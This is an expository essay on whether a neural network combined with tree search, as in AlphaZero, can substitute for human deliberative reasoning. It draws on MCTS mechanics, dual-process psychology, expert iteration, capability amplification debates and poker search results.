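# Whether a feed-forward network with tree search can stand in for deliberative reasoning

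## Feed-forward networks, tree search and deliberation explained

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go in 2017 by playing against itself. DeepMind, an AI laboratory in London, built it from a neural network and a tree search. The network takes in a board position and, in one quick calculation, produces a probability for every move and an estimate of how the game will end. The tree search tries out sequences of moves from that position, uses the network to assess the resulting positions, and chooses a move.

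A feed-forward network with tree search resembles a strong human player, who sees a promising move at a glance and then spends ten minutes checking it. Some researchers think this combination does what slow human thinking does. Others think slow thinking adds something more, such as a way of describing the problem before the search begins. A third view is that explicit search is a temporary aid that enough training can make unnecessary. Much of the disagreement comes from writers using the same words differently, so the definitions come first.

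### The network

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write AlphaZero's network as a function:

(p, v) = f(s)

The input s is the position. The output p, the policy, is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move. The output v, the value, is the expected result, counting a loss as −1, a draw as 0 and a win as +1. A value of 0.3 could mean either a 65% chance of winning and a 35% chance of losing, or a 50% chance of winning, a 30% chance of drawing and a 20% chance of losing.

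For chess, the input is 119 eight-by-eight grids. Most of them mark where each kind of piece stands, now and in the seven previous positions, and the rest record such things as castling rights. The policy assigns probabilities to 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probabilities of illegal moves to zero and rescales the rest. Earlier versions of DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, used one network to propose moves and another to predict the winner. AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, merged the two (DeepMind, 2017).

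A feed-forward network turns an input into an output through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by learned weights, adds them up and passes the results on. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning and games, describes the AlphaZero network as 20 residual blocks, each of which is a small group of layers that adds its output to its own input. The network is called "feed-forward" because the numbers move from the first block to the last and never return to an earlier one. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass.

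The network therefore spends the same computation on every position. A forced recapture that a beginner would find takes exactly as many multiplications as a position where the only winning plan runs fifteen moves deep. The engineers set this amount when they chose the number of layers, and the network cannot run its layers again when a position is hard. This limits how many steps can follow one another within a pass, although the network can still play some positions better than others, and some of the twenty blocks may compute something about future moves. Further steps have to come from a search, from layers that run repeatedly (a recurrent network), or from text that a language model writes and then reads (a chain of thought).

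### Work done in advance and work done on the spot

Machine-learning researchers call computation "amortised" when a program does it during training so that it can later produce an answer at once. The term comes from accounting, where a firm spreads the cost of a machine over the years it is used. After 44 million games of chess training, AlphaZero's network could evaluate a new position in one forward pass. Search-based computation, or direct optimisation, starts afresh on each problem, generating candidate answers and comparing them.

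Both ideas have a compact form in Bayesian statistics, where a typical task is to infer from an observation x which hidden cause z probably produced it. The answer is a probability distribution q over the possible causes, and a set of numbers θ fixes the shape of q. Search-based computation takes the one observation at hand and looks for the best θ:

θ*(x) = argmin over θ of KL[ q(z; θ) ‖ p(x, z) ]

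"Argmin" means the θ that minimizes the expression after it, p(x, z) is the joint probability of the cause and the observation, and KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how badly q fits. Strictly, q should match the probability of z given x, but that differs from p(x, z) only by a factor that does not depend on θ, so the same θ is best either way.

Amortised computation fits a function f, with adjustable weights φ, to a collection of observations whose answers are already available:

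φ* = argmin over φ of E[ L( θ*(x), f(x; φ) ) ]

L penalises the gap between the known answer and the function's output, and E averages over the collection. When a new observation arrives, the program returns f(x; φ*) and stops. Both formulas contain a minimisation. Search-based computation minimises over answers to the present problem, whereas amortised computation minimises over the weights of a function meant for all problems and finishes before the present problem arrives.

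In chess, x is a position and the answer is a move. A program that worked only from the rules, with no stored knowledge about good and bad positions, would be at the search-based end of a spectrum, and a network that played its own most probable move without searching would be at the amortised end. Real programs lie in between. Stockfish, the traditional chess engine that AlphaZero played in 2017, examined 70 million positions a second, but it also relied on work done in advance, because it scored those positions with features that human experts had designed and tuned. AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and applied far more stored knowledge to each one.

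With unlimited time, a tree search would find the best move in any chess position, because the rules determine which move is best. In practice, the tree grows too fast for any computer to search it completely. A network with unlimited training would learn the best possible summary of its examples, but more training on the same examples may not help if they never contained the right idea or if a new position is unlike all of them. Search is slow on every problem, while a network answers every problem quickly, including those where a quick answer is wrong.

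### AlphaZero's search, step by step

The search keeps a tree in memory. The root is the present position, the branches are moves, and each further node is a position that some sequence of moves would produce. For every move in the tree the program stores a prior P (the network's probability for that move), a visit count n and an average value Q. The search then repeats one routine, a simulation, many times:

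1. Select. Starting at the root, the program picks the move with the highest score, goes to the resulting position, picks again there, and continues until it reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Expand. It adds that position to the tree, along with the legal moves from it.
3. Evaluate. It runs the network once on the new position. The policy supplies the priors for the new moves and the value supplies an estimate of the result. If the game is over at that point, the rules give the result and the estimate is not needed.
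4. Back up. It carries the value back along the path to the root, adds one to the visit count of every move on the way and updates every average. The sign flips at each step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The score in the selection step is

Q + c · P · √N(parent) / (1 + n)

where N(parent) is the number of visits to the position in which the choice arises and c is a constant that sets the weight of exploration. Q favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for moves that the network rates highly and the search has neglected. Each visit to a move raises n and shrinks its bonus. Visits to the other moves raise N(parent), so the bonus of a neglected move creeps upward, though only with the square root.

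When the simulations run out, the program plays the move with the most visits. This is usually also the move with the best average, but the visit count is more reliable because a move can have a high average after one lucky simulation, while it collects many visits only if its average stays high. During training, the program picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, for variety. Silver and colleagues used 800 simulations per move in training, which took about 40 milliseconds in chess. In matches the program had a minute per move, enough to search nearly five million positions at the speed they report.

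All this depends on exact knowledge of the rules. Ordinary program code, not the network, works out what the board will look like after a capture, when a game has ended and who has won.

### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and the network gives A a prior of 0.7, B 0.2 and C 0.1. Without a search, the program would play A. A is a capture that looks good until the search reaches the opponent's reply, so the first simulation through A returns +0.1 and every later one returns −0.6. B is a quiet move that always returns +0.3. (The values would vary more in a real search.) In this example, c is 1, the average of an unvisited move is 0, and N(parent) is 1 plus all visits to the three moves. The extra 1 counts the network's initial evaluation of the root.

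In the first simulation, N(parent) is 1 and the averages are all 0, so the scores are just the priors. The search picks A, which scores 0.7, and the simulation returns +0.1. In the second, N(parent) is 2 and A has one visit, so A scores 0.1 + 0.7 × 1.414 / 2 = 0.595, still well ahead of B at 0.283. The search picks A again, goes one move deeper and finds the refutation, which lowers A's average to −0.25. The full run is as follows.

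| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move selected | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 | A | +0.1 |
| 2 | 0.595 | 0.283 | 0.141 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.154 | 0.346 | 0.173 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.217 | 0.500 | 0.200 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.272 | 0.449 | 0.224 | B | +0.3 |
| 6 | 0.322 | 0.422 | 0.245 | B | +0.3 |
| 7 | 0.367 | 0.406 | 0.265 | B | +0.3 |
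| 8 | 0.410 | 0.394 | 0.283 | A | −0.6 |

After eight simulations, A has 3 visits, B has 5 and C has none. The program plays B, so the search has changed the network's first choice.

In the eighth simulation, the search returns to A, a move it has already rated poorly, because A's high prior keeps its bonus large while B's bonus shrinks with every visit. The return visit uses one simulation and lowers A's average to −0.37, after which A drops well behind. C shows how much influence the network keeps over the search. Because C's prior is only 0.1, it would get its first visit in the fourteenth simulation if the run continued under the same assumptions. A search of eight simulations would therefore miss C even if it were a winning move.

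AlphaZero also uses these visit counts in training, adjusting the policy towards their proportions (here 3/8, 5/8 and 0). This loop is known as expert iteration.

### Why "Monte Carlo", and why averages

The procedure is called Monte Carlo tree search, although none of its four steps involves chance. The name comes from older programs, which evaluated a position by repeatedly playing the game out to its end with random or nearly random moves and counting the wins. "Monte Carlo" is the general term for estimating a quantity from random samples. The original AlphaGo still played out games this way and combined their results with those of a value network. AlphaZero instead stops each simulation at the first new position and uses the network's value for it. Some randomness remains in training, where the program adds noise to the priors at the root so that it will try unusual moves.

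AlphaZero kept the averaging from the older method. Traditional chess engines instead use minimax, which carries back to the root the value of the line in which each side plays its best reply. They use alpha-beta pruning to skip branches that cannot change the result. In the example, minimax would have lowered A's value to −0.6 as soon as the search found the refutation. AlphaZero's average was −0.25 at that point and had fallen only to −0.37 by the end.

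Silver and colleagues give a reason for averaging despite this sluggishness. A neural network's values contain errors, and minimax selects extreme values, so it tends to carry the largest error in the tree back to the root. Averaging over many positions partly cancels the errors. The argument is plausible, but they do not test it in isolation by running the same network under both kinds of search. It also applies only to errors in different directions. If the network's values are wrong in the same direction for a whole family of positions, averaging does not remove the error.

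### What psychologists mean by deliberation

Psychologists usually start from dual-process theory, a family of theories that divide human thinking into an intuitive and a reflective kind. This discussion follows the version in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013), which calls the two kinds Type 1 and Type 2 processing and defines the difference between them narrowly.

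Type 1 processes run autonomously when the right stimulus appears and make hardly any demand on working memory, the small store that holds the information a person is currently using. Examples include recognising a face and using a skill practised until it became automatic. A master's immediate sense of where a piece belongs seems to be such a skill.

Type 2 processes need working memory and involve what Stanovich calls cognitive decoupling, which means keeping an imagined situation separate from the real one. A chess player considering a knight move has to picture the board with the knight on its new square and reason about that board while remembering that the knight has not moved. Without this separation, people could not suppose anything, because they would confuse their suppositions with their beliefs.

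On this account, other features that people associate with deliberation are typical of it but do not define it. Type 2 thinking tends to be slow, serial and conscious, and it often gives the better answer on laboratory puzzles. But Evans and Stanovich reject as fallacies the claims that intuition always causes bias and reflection always gives correct answers, and that fast processing must be Type 1. So if a program takes longer over a move and plays a better one, that is not enough to show that it deliberates in their sense.

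Evans and Stanovich draw part of their evidence from syllogisms in which logic and belief conflict. In experiments that Evans published with two colleagues in 1983, people had to say whether a conclusion followed from its premises. They accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable ones, such as a proof that some vitamin tablets are not nutritional. They also accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 10% of those with unbelievable ones. Evans and Stanovich concede to their critics that this pattern alone shows two influences on the answer, not two processes. They put more weight on the finding that when experimenters hurry people or give them something else to remember, logical accuracy falls and the influence of belief grows. If the added burden only made the task harder, we would expect more guessing,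 which would weaken the influence of both logic and belief.

Most general readers know the distinction by the labels "System 1" and "System 2". Stanovich introduced them in 1999 as neutral umbrella terms, and Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made them famous. Stanovich and Evans have since stopped using them, and many researchers now refer to types instead. One reason is that the labels suggest exactly two systems in the brain, a stronger claim than most theorists want to make. "System 1" covers many unrelated processes, from emotional reactions to reading. The labels also encouraged people to assume that long lists of paired features (fast and slow, unconscious and conscious, associative and rule-based) always occur together. Because the features often occur separately, critics could refute this version of the theory, which hardly anyone held.

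The narrower definition has not ended the dispute. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, objects that they bring back distinctions they had earlier rejected and end up with something close to the single-process model they oppose. *Old Wine in a New Bottle* argues that the rival labels are interchangeable because swapping them in a sentence does not change its meaning. This shows that people use the terms loosely, but not that the theories behind them make the same predictions. *Emotion Beyond Bias* raises a more serious difficulty, based on work suggesting that people can have correct logical intuitions without deliberate effort. If so, sensitivity to logic no longer distinguishes Type 2 thinking from Type 1, and the two-type distinction has less to explain.

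Türkoğlu and Demir's September 2026 review, *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, describes a shift from two systems side by side towards a hierarchy, in which reflective thinking uses working memory to manipulate and transform what the automatic processes supply. On this view, deliberation is a way of organising intuitions, which makes it more like AlphaZero's search, since that search is little more than repeated calls to the network controlled by a selection rule.

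### Three questions to keep apart

The claim that a network with search can stand in for deliberation may mean any of three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

In board games, playing matches can settle whether a feed-forward network with tree search reaches answers as good as those from deliberative reasoning. AlphaZero, one such system, lost none of its 100 match games against Stockfish in 2017, and Stockfish was already stronger than any human player.

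Results cannot show whether tree search works in the same way as human deliberation. Stockfish beat human players while examining tens of millions of positions a second, and nobody took that for a model of human thought. Silver and colleagues call AlphaZero's more selective search "arguably a more 'human-like' approach" because it examined about a thousand times fewer positions than Stockfish, but eighty thousand a second is still far more than any person can examine. The search only partly fits the psychologists' definition. It keeps imagined positions separate from the real one, because each has its own node in the tree and the actual board stays as it is. But it has nothing like the narrow limits of human working memory, which may shape how people plan in ways that a large tree search does not need to imitate.

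DeepMind's algorithm is general in the sense that it learned three different games with almost the same settings. But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and, as *Learning to Play* points out, a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. In all three games, the programmers also supplied the board, the legal moves and the rule for who has won. People can deliberate about a wider range of problems, such as whether to change careers, where there is no list of legal moves and no final position that a rule could score.

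## The case that a network with search is enough

The idea that deliberation is a kind of search is much older than AlphaZero. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped found artificial intelligence research and also studied how people solve problems, described it in their 1975 Turing Award lecture. The modern case adds a training loop, in which search improves on a network's intuitions, and evidence that a brief search can outperform extensive stored knowledge.

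### Problem solving as heuristic search

In *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry* (1975), Newell and Simon proposed the heuristic search hypothesis, which holds that a system solves problems by "generating and progressively modifying symbol structures until it produces a solution structure". A symbol structure is any expression the system can store and alter, such as an equation or a description of a chess position. They define stating a problem as supplying a test for solutions and a generator of candidates, and solving it as generating a candidate that passes the test.

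Their simplest example is the equation AX + B = CX + D. A poor generator would guess numbers for X and try each one. A better generator compares the equation with the form of a solution, X = E, and removes the differences by subtracting CX from both sides, then subtracting B, then dividing by A − C. A search with b options at each of d steps can grow to about b^d branches, but here b is 1 because the generator never produces a wrong step.

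The hypothesis rules out a separate faculty of insight that produces answers without generating and testing candidates. It also rules out measuring intelligence by the amount of search. Newell and Simon noted that chess grandmasters seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and attributed this to knowledge built into the move generator. They thought a chess master might need to store about 50,000 patterns, and that recognising a pattern could replace search.

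The chess programs of the 1970s used what they discovered about a position only at that position, so they had to rediscover the same facts all over the tree. Newell and Simon wanted a way to carry such information to other positions where it held, which a trained network later provided. Their prediction that sheer speed was an unpromising route to good chess was less accurate, since IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 largely through speed.

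The hypothesis is so broad that it gives only weak support to tree search in particular. If solving a linear equation without a wrong step counts as search, so does almost any step-by-step reasoning. Newell and Simon also left open how a system arrives at a suitable set of candidates and moves, though they suggested that this might itself be a search.

### Expert iteration

In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), Anthony, Tian and Barber drew on dual-process theory, comparing a network that picks moves without look-ahead to System 1 and a tree search to System 2. They argued that when people study a game, good intuitions direct their analysis to promising moves, and repeated analysis improves their intuitions. They built a program with the same loop and called the method expert iteration. DeepMind independently developed a version for AlphaGo Zero.

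The network is the "apprentice" and the search is the "expert". Each round has four steps:

1. The apprentice plays games against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert, a tree search guided by the apprentice, analyses each position.
3. The program trains a new apprentice to reproduce the expert's conclusions.
4. It puts the new apprentice into the search, which gives a stronger expert for the next round.

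The third step needs a precise target. The obvious choice is the move that the search finally selected. Anthony and colleagues instead used the share of visits that each move received, and trained the network to minimise

L = −Σ [n(s,a) / n(s)] · log π(a|s)

Here n(s,a) is the number of times the search tried move a in position s, n(s) is the total number of simulations, π(a|s) is the network's probability for the move, and the sum runs over all moves. In the example above, the network's original probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 give a loss of 1.14 (with natural logarithms). The loss reaches its minimum, 0.66, when the probabilities equal the visit shares, 3/8, 5/8 and 0.

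Visit shares carry more information than the selected move alone. When two moves are about equally good, the search divides its visits between them, so training penalizes the network only slightly for preferring the wrong one. Training can then concentrate the network's limited accuracy on positions where the choice matters. Anthony and colleagues compared the two training targets on 100,000 positions. Both networks failed to predict the search's move about 47% of the time, but the one trained on visit shares was about 50 Elo points stronger.

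Their test game was Hex, in which two players take turns placing stones on a board of hexagonal cells, each trying to connect one pair of opposite edges. They used a nine-by-nine board and 10,000 simulations per move. The first expert was a plain tree search that evaluated positions by random playouts. After training on 400,000 of its moves, the network without search won 87 of 162 games against it. A search guided by this network then won 97% of its games against the plain search. The network made each simulation take twice as long, but doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%.

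Anthony and colleagues next compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, a standard training method that plays whole games with the network alone and makes the moves of won games more probable. Both methods began with the same network. Averaged over five runs, expert iteration produced stronger networks with fewer network evaluations, and it improved steadily from round to round. They explain that a search considers several replies to each move, so the network does not learn plans that work only against its current opponent. Their count of network evaluations leaves out the random playouts that the search also ran, which may make expert iteration look somewhat more efficient than it was.

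The finished program also played MoHex 1.0, the latest publicly available version of a program family that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex used a hand-built theorem prover to discard bad moves, whereas expert iteration had started from the rules alone. With about 0.3 seconds per move, the finished program won 75.3% of games against MoHex at the same number of simulations. It still won 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations, and 55.6% when MoHex had four seconds per move and a special endgame solver.

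### Why the loop climbs, and when it stops

The argument for the loop is a matter of bookkeeping. Searching with a network gives better moves than the network alone. Training stores part of this improvement in the network, and the next search starts from the improved network. In each round,

new strength = old strength + gain from search − loss in imitation

The network improves as long as search adds more playing strength than is lost when the network learns to imitate it. In the Hex experiments, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat search-based experts from earlier in training, so the network had learned more than those earlier searches could find.

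Imitation does not always work this well. Anthony and colleagues describe an earlier group that trained a network to copy a tree search on Atari video games. Even after 800,000 examples, the network performed much worse than the search. The network must be large enough to represent what the search finds, and its training positions must resemble those that arise when it plays. Anthony and colleagues therefore took training positions from the apprentice's own games.

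The search must also keep trying moves that the network rates poorly. If training matched the visit shares in the worked example exactly, C would have a prior of 0. Its score in the next search would then stay at 0, below B's average of 0.3, so the search would never visit it and the omission would become permanent. To prevent this, AlphaZero adds noise during training, and the Hex program gives rarely visited moves a bonus that does not depend on the network.

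Finally, the network needs correction from an outside source. In Hex, the rules determine exactly where each move leads and who has won a finished game. Without a reliable result, the search and the network could produce the same wrong judgement, and the loop would stop improving them because neither could correct the other.

### Other ways of amplifying a fast judge

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued that tree search is only one way to run the training loop used in AlphaGo Zero. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), he described a fast policy A and an "amplification" procedure that calls A many times to reach a better judgement than a single call would give. Training teaches A to produce the better judgement directly, which makes the amplified version stronger. In AlphaGo Zero, A is the network and the amplification is tree search. In other systems, A might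 answer questions, and the amplification might split a hard question into parts for A to answer. A might also "think longer" by repeatedly updating a written workspace.

Christiano was working on alignment, the problem of building AI systems that pursue what people want. He hoped that a system with acceptable aims could become more capable by thinking longer without changing those aims. His proposal also strengthens the case that repeated fast judgement can replace deliberation, because it extends the case to problems with no board and no list of moves. However, tree search is no longer essential to this broader case.

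Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), objected to using AlphaGo as the model in a critique that MIRI published with Christiano's replies. He pointed out that tree search is an algorithm whose results can feed further rounds of the same algorithm, and that a win or a loss provides an exact standard. He then imagined a recurrent network whose Go moves improve somewhat when it runs for more cycles. An engineer could train another network to jump straight to the state that the first one reaches after 100 cycles, run it for another 200 cycles, and repeat. If the original network can improve only up to a point, this procedure will stall. It has what Newell and Simon called a generator but no test, because no outside result shows whether its moves are getting better.

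Yudkowsky concluded that amplification works only if the thing being amplified is already capable of becoming very smart in the limit. In a comment on the example, Christiano agreed that amplification could do no better than letting a person think for as long as they liked. He did not consider this a serious limit, because he expected people to reach good enough answers eventually.

Yudkowsky also doubted that hard thinking breaks into short pieces. He imagined a series of agents who work for one day each, starting from arithmetic and reaching algebra by evening, and asked how they could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they carried out instructions they did not understand, he argued, the intelligence would be in the instructions. Christiano called this a disagreement about how far people can decompose cognitive work, and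 proposed settling it with experiments on simpler tasks.

Generating more answers from a language model and taking the most common one can stop helping when there is no outside test of the answers. Brown's lecture slides, *RL for LLMs* (2026), report that this method raised the score of Minerva, a Google language model, from 33.6% to 50.3% on a set of mathematics problems, but that the gains levelled off before 100 answers. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on Brown's lecture, explains that the answers may share the same mistakes and that the right answer may not be the most common one. The underlying network also has to be good enough to begin with. According to *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Latent Space's notes to an interview with Brown, reasoning in language models could have succeeded only after GPT-4.

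### What brief search was worth in poker

Noam Brown's best-known evidence comes from his work on poker at Carnegie Mellon University. In 2015, his group's program lost an 80,000-hand match to four leading professionals. It had played almost a trillion hands in training, but it spent about 10 milliseconds on each decision, while the professionals sometimes thought for minutes. In a TED talk that VoiceTube transcribed, Brown said 20 seconds of thinking in a hand improved the program as much as making the model 100,000 times larger and training it 100,000 times longer.

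His slides cite Brown and Sandholm's *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (2017) for this comparison. Their program first computed a strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified game that grouped similar situations into buckets and treated every situation in a bucket alike. More buckets meant a larger model. During play, the program recomputed its strategy for the rest of the hand in finer detail. Brown and Sandholm measured exploitability, which is how much more a strategy loses to a perfect opponent than ideal play would, in thousandths of a big blind (a compulsory bet) per hand. The last column below gives results for the search variant that generally did best.

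| Game | Buckets | Blueprint alone | With search |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Small flop hold'em | 200 | 88.7 | 9.6 |
| Small flop hold'em | 30,000 | 9.1 | 1.7 |
| Large flop hold'em | 200 | 283.7 | 49.1 |
| Large flop hold'em | 30,000 | 41.4 | 8.8 |
| Turn hold'em | 200 | 684.6 | 113.3 |
| Turn hold'em | 20,000 | 345.5 | 70.7 |

In small flop hold'em, search with 200 buckets did almost as well as a blueprint with 150 times as many. The effect was greater in turn hold'em, where making the blueprint 100 times larger only halved its exploitability, while search cut it to a sixth. If that trend continued, matching the search would take a blueprint about 180,000 times larger, which is close to Brown's figure of 100,000. But that blueprint would have some 36 million buckets, and the game has only 55 million situations for each sequence of bets. The trend would have to break near that point, because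 a blueprint with one bucket per situation loses nothing by grouping. The measurements therefore support a factor of well over 100 in this game, but 100,000 is an extrapolation.

These programs also differed from AlphaZero in that the blueprint was not a neural network and the search computed a balanced strategy for both players instead of sampling promising lines. The results support the broader claim that computation during play can help far more than computation in advance. Libratus, the program that used these methods, beat four top professionals over 120,000 hands in 2017. Brown reports the statistical significance of the win as 99.98% in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*. However, comparing the two matches does not isolate the effect of search, because Brown's group had redesigned the whole program.

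Search can also make play worse. In large flop hold'em with 30,000 buckets, the simplest form of search raised exploitability from 41.4 to 396.8. This search assumed that the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, but a real opponent may not have.

Brown and Sandholm explain the difficulty with a coin game. Player 1 sees the result of a toss and can either sell the coin or let Player 2 guess. A correct guess costs Player 1 a dollar, and a wrong guess earns Player 1 a dollar. If Player 1 gains $0.50 by selling on heads and loses $0.50 by selling on tails, Player 2 should guess heads 25% of the time. If those two values are swapped, Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time, although the payoffs for guessing are the same. In chess, the current position and the moves from it are enough to find the best move. But here the best guessing strategy depends on what Player 1 could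 have earned by selling, so a search that looks only at the current branch can go wrong. The loop depends on search improving the policy, which requires a search suited to the problem.

### Slow thinking as a chain of fast steps

Kaj Sotala, a writer on AI and the mind, makes a psychological argument for the same view in *System 2 as working-memory augmented System 1 reasoning*. He starts from Evans and Stanovich's definition of Type 2 thinking, which includes reliance on working memory. He argues that working memory cannot produce anything by itself, so Type 2 thinking must consist largely of fast, automatic steps whose results pass through working memory.

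Sotala's main example is 17 × 24. Most people cannot see the answer at once, but they can see that 10 × 24 is 240. They keep that result and the original problem in mind, work out that 7 × 24 is 168, and add 168 to 240 to get 408. Learned rules determine which automatic step comes next. Sotala applies the same analysis to ten activities that Kahneman listed as System 2. To count the letter "a" on a page, for example, a person recognises each "a" automatically and adds one to a running total in working memory.

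AlphaZero is organised similarly. Its network makes fast judgements, its tree stores the results, and its selection rule determines where to apply the network next. If Sotala is right, repeating fast judgements under the control of a rule is enough for at least some deliberation. But his evidence is modest, because he argues from a definition and relies partly on how the steps feel to him.

His account also doesn't require a tree. The multiplication follows a single sequence of steps, without comparing alternatives or carrying values back to an earlier choice. It needs a loop and a memory, which a recurrent network or a language model writing out its steps could also provide. Newell and Simon would still call this search, with one branch at every step, but search in that broad sense gives no reason to prefer AlphaZero's design to the other two.

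AlphaZero and people also choose their steps differently. AlphaZero applies one selection rule, written by its programmers, to every position. In Sotala's account, people learn many such rules, including some bad ones, and must recognise which one fits the problem.

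## The case that deliberation involves more than search

AlphaZero's programmers defined the possible positions and moves in advance, and the search compares sequences of those moves. People who think a problem through often seem instead to rule out a whole class of moves for a single reason, or to find a new description that makes the problem easy. Critics of the search view take such cases as evidence that deliberation includes more than search, although some would call the extra part another kind of search.

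### Searching over models instead of moves

In *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* (2020), Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, considered whether the network design behind language models could reach human-level general intelligence (AGI). He argued that the brain searches through "generative models", his term for pieces of stored knowledge that predict what a person will perceive or what will happen next. He thinks people understand a situation by finding the combination of models that fits it best, and that they plan in nearly the same way.

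Byrnes's simplest illustration is a program that recognises handwritten digits. An ordinary network takes in the pixels and outputs a digit. His program instead has ten models, one for each digit, and calculates how well each could account for the picture. A brain would have far more than ten models, and they would also make predictions about one another. Compatible models can combine, so a person can picture a purple jar without having seen one. The models for "stationary" and "dancing" contradict each other, so they do not combine.

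A search of this kind gives better results the longer it runs. For example, someone may stare at a picture of a camouflaged animal for a minute before suddenly seeing it. The search can also answer questions that would be very hard to learn to answer directly. A student can learn what differentiating both sides of an equation does, then imagine doing it to see if it helps. Learning to look at any theorem and immediately name the first step of its proof would be far harder.

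Byrnes explains new concepts in the same way. A physics student learning the term "quantum capacitance" builds the idea out of familiar ones, and their knowledge of physics rules out most of the wrong versions, so a couple of explanations may be enough. One model can also activate another, and then a third that depends on what the second produced. Byrnes calls the result an "ad hoc crappy serial computer" and identifies it with deliberation, citing Sotala's account of slow thinking as a chain of fast steps.

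In the comments, Byrnes said he doubted that human planning works much like Monte Carlo tree search, although people can learn to carry out such a search. To put a book into a nearly full bag, for example, a tree search would start from the present arrangement and try out movements. Byrnes thinks a person starts from the requirement that the book end up in the bag, looks for an imagined scene that meets it without ripping the bag or squashing the contents, and then fills in the movements. When a plan has too many steps to imagine at once, people also group steps into units and reason by analogy.

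Byrnes calls deliberation a search throughout, so his argument is about what it searches. He based the argument on everyday examples and on theories of the brain that he considered promising, and he posted it with "very low confidence". One commenter pointed out that he had described something central to human thought without showing that intelligence requires it. Another doubted that generative models are easier to learn, since children can tell cats from dogs long before they can draw either. Byrnes replied that the hard part of drawing is copying the imagined cat onto paper, but he conceded that his case was less obvious for images than for proofs and inventions. The independent researcher Gwern Branwen objected that a network can absorb most of what a tree search finds. In 2023, Byrnes added a warning to the essay not to assume he still agreed with all or even most of it.

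### A chess player who looks for constraints

*Reasoning is not search*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a sharper line. Its author describes a combination from an online chess game and argues that hardly any tree search went into it. The author had Black and was behind in material and short of time. A rook and a bishop were aiming at the pawn on g2, in front of White's king, but another black rook stood in the bishop's way on d5. The reasoning went as follows:

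1. White was about to play a bishop to g3, which would block the g-file and end the attack. Black therefore had to open the bishop's diagonal immediately by moving the rook from d5.
2. Most moves of that rook would let White check with the queen on h3 and then play the bishop to g3. Only three avoided this. Black chose one that sacrificed the rook on h5, and White's queen took it.
3. Black now had to keep making threats. Capturing on g2 with the bishop would again have allowed White's bishop to reach g3, so Black captured with the other rook, and the king went into the corner.
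4. Black could now move this rook away and uncover a check from the bishop. White could block most of these checks by advancing the f-pawn, so Black used the rook to capture that pawn. The king stepped out, the rook returned to g2 with check, and the king went back.
5. White could still block the next check with a rook on f3, as long as the queen on h5 protected that square. Only one rook move, to g4, cut the queen off. White blocked anyway, and Black's bishop captured the rook with checkmate.

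At each step the author states a requirement, then looks for a move that meets it. Some requirements come from outside the board, such as the time on the clock. In another game they might include the tournament standings or the opponent's style. The author argues that adding constraints until nothing is left to search is a powerful way to reason, and expects it to matter most on open-ended problems.

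A commenter replied that good move ordering achieves the same thing. With alpha-beta pruning, a program that tries the best moves first has little left to examine. The author, who had programmed alpha-beta pruning, answered that people narrow a search by using the problem's own structure, which may be new and unique to it. The author added that programs search orders of magnitude more than people do because no existing pruning method comes close to this.

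Arithmetic supports the author. If every position has 35 legal moves, looking six moves ahead (three by each side) produces about 1.8 billion final positions. Even with perfect move ordering, alpha-beta pruning has to examine about 86,000 of them. Someone who sees that only three rook moves deserve attention has narrowed the search much further. But the commenter has a point about the end of this game. From the capture on g2, Black gave check on every move and left White very few legal replies, so a well-ordered search would also have been very small.

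The rook sacrifice is harder to judge because it was not a check, so White had many possible replies. The essay covers only the capture and gives no reason for rejecting one of the other two rook moves. A search would have examined these alternatives. The author may have seen that they failed or may have been lucky, and we cannot tell which from an account written months after the game.

The author later added a passage by Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction and analogy. Mitchell says that good human players do not search very much. She says they use abstraction to recognise the kind of position they face, and the better they are at abstraction, the less they need to search. This is a milder claim than the essay's title, and Newell and Simon said much the same when they attributed grandmasters' small searches to stored patterns. An advocate of search can accept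 it and ask for a better network. The harder cases for the search view are those in which the player has to form a useful new abstraction during the game.

### What one simulation leaves for the next

In the chess example, the author had to notice only once that a white bishop on g3 would end the attack. That finding ruled out most of the rook moves and, a move later, capturing with the bishop. AlphaZero has no place to store such a finding.

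Each simulation passes only the search tree to the next, with its priors, visit counts and average values. These numbers show how promising a move looks, but not why. If a defence fails in one branch, its average value falls there, but the same defence in a neighbouring branch keeps the prior the network gave it. The network's weights stay fixed during a game, so it cannot learn during the search that the defence does not work in this game.

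Suppose it takes 500 simulations to refute a certain defence and the opponent can try it in 40 branches. AlphaZero would use 20,000 simulations to refute it 40 times. At 80,000 positions a second, this takes a quarter of a second, which helps to explain why a program can play superb chess without general findings that apply across branches. The repetition matters more when each step takes a lot of computation or when the same refutation has to be found again at every level of a deep tree.

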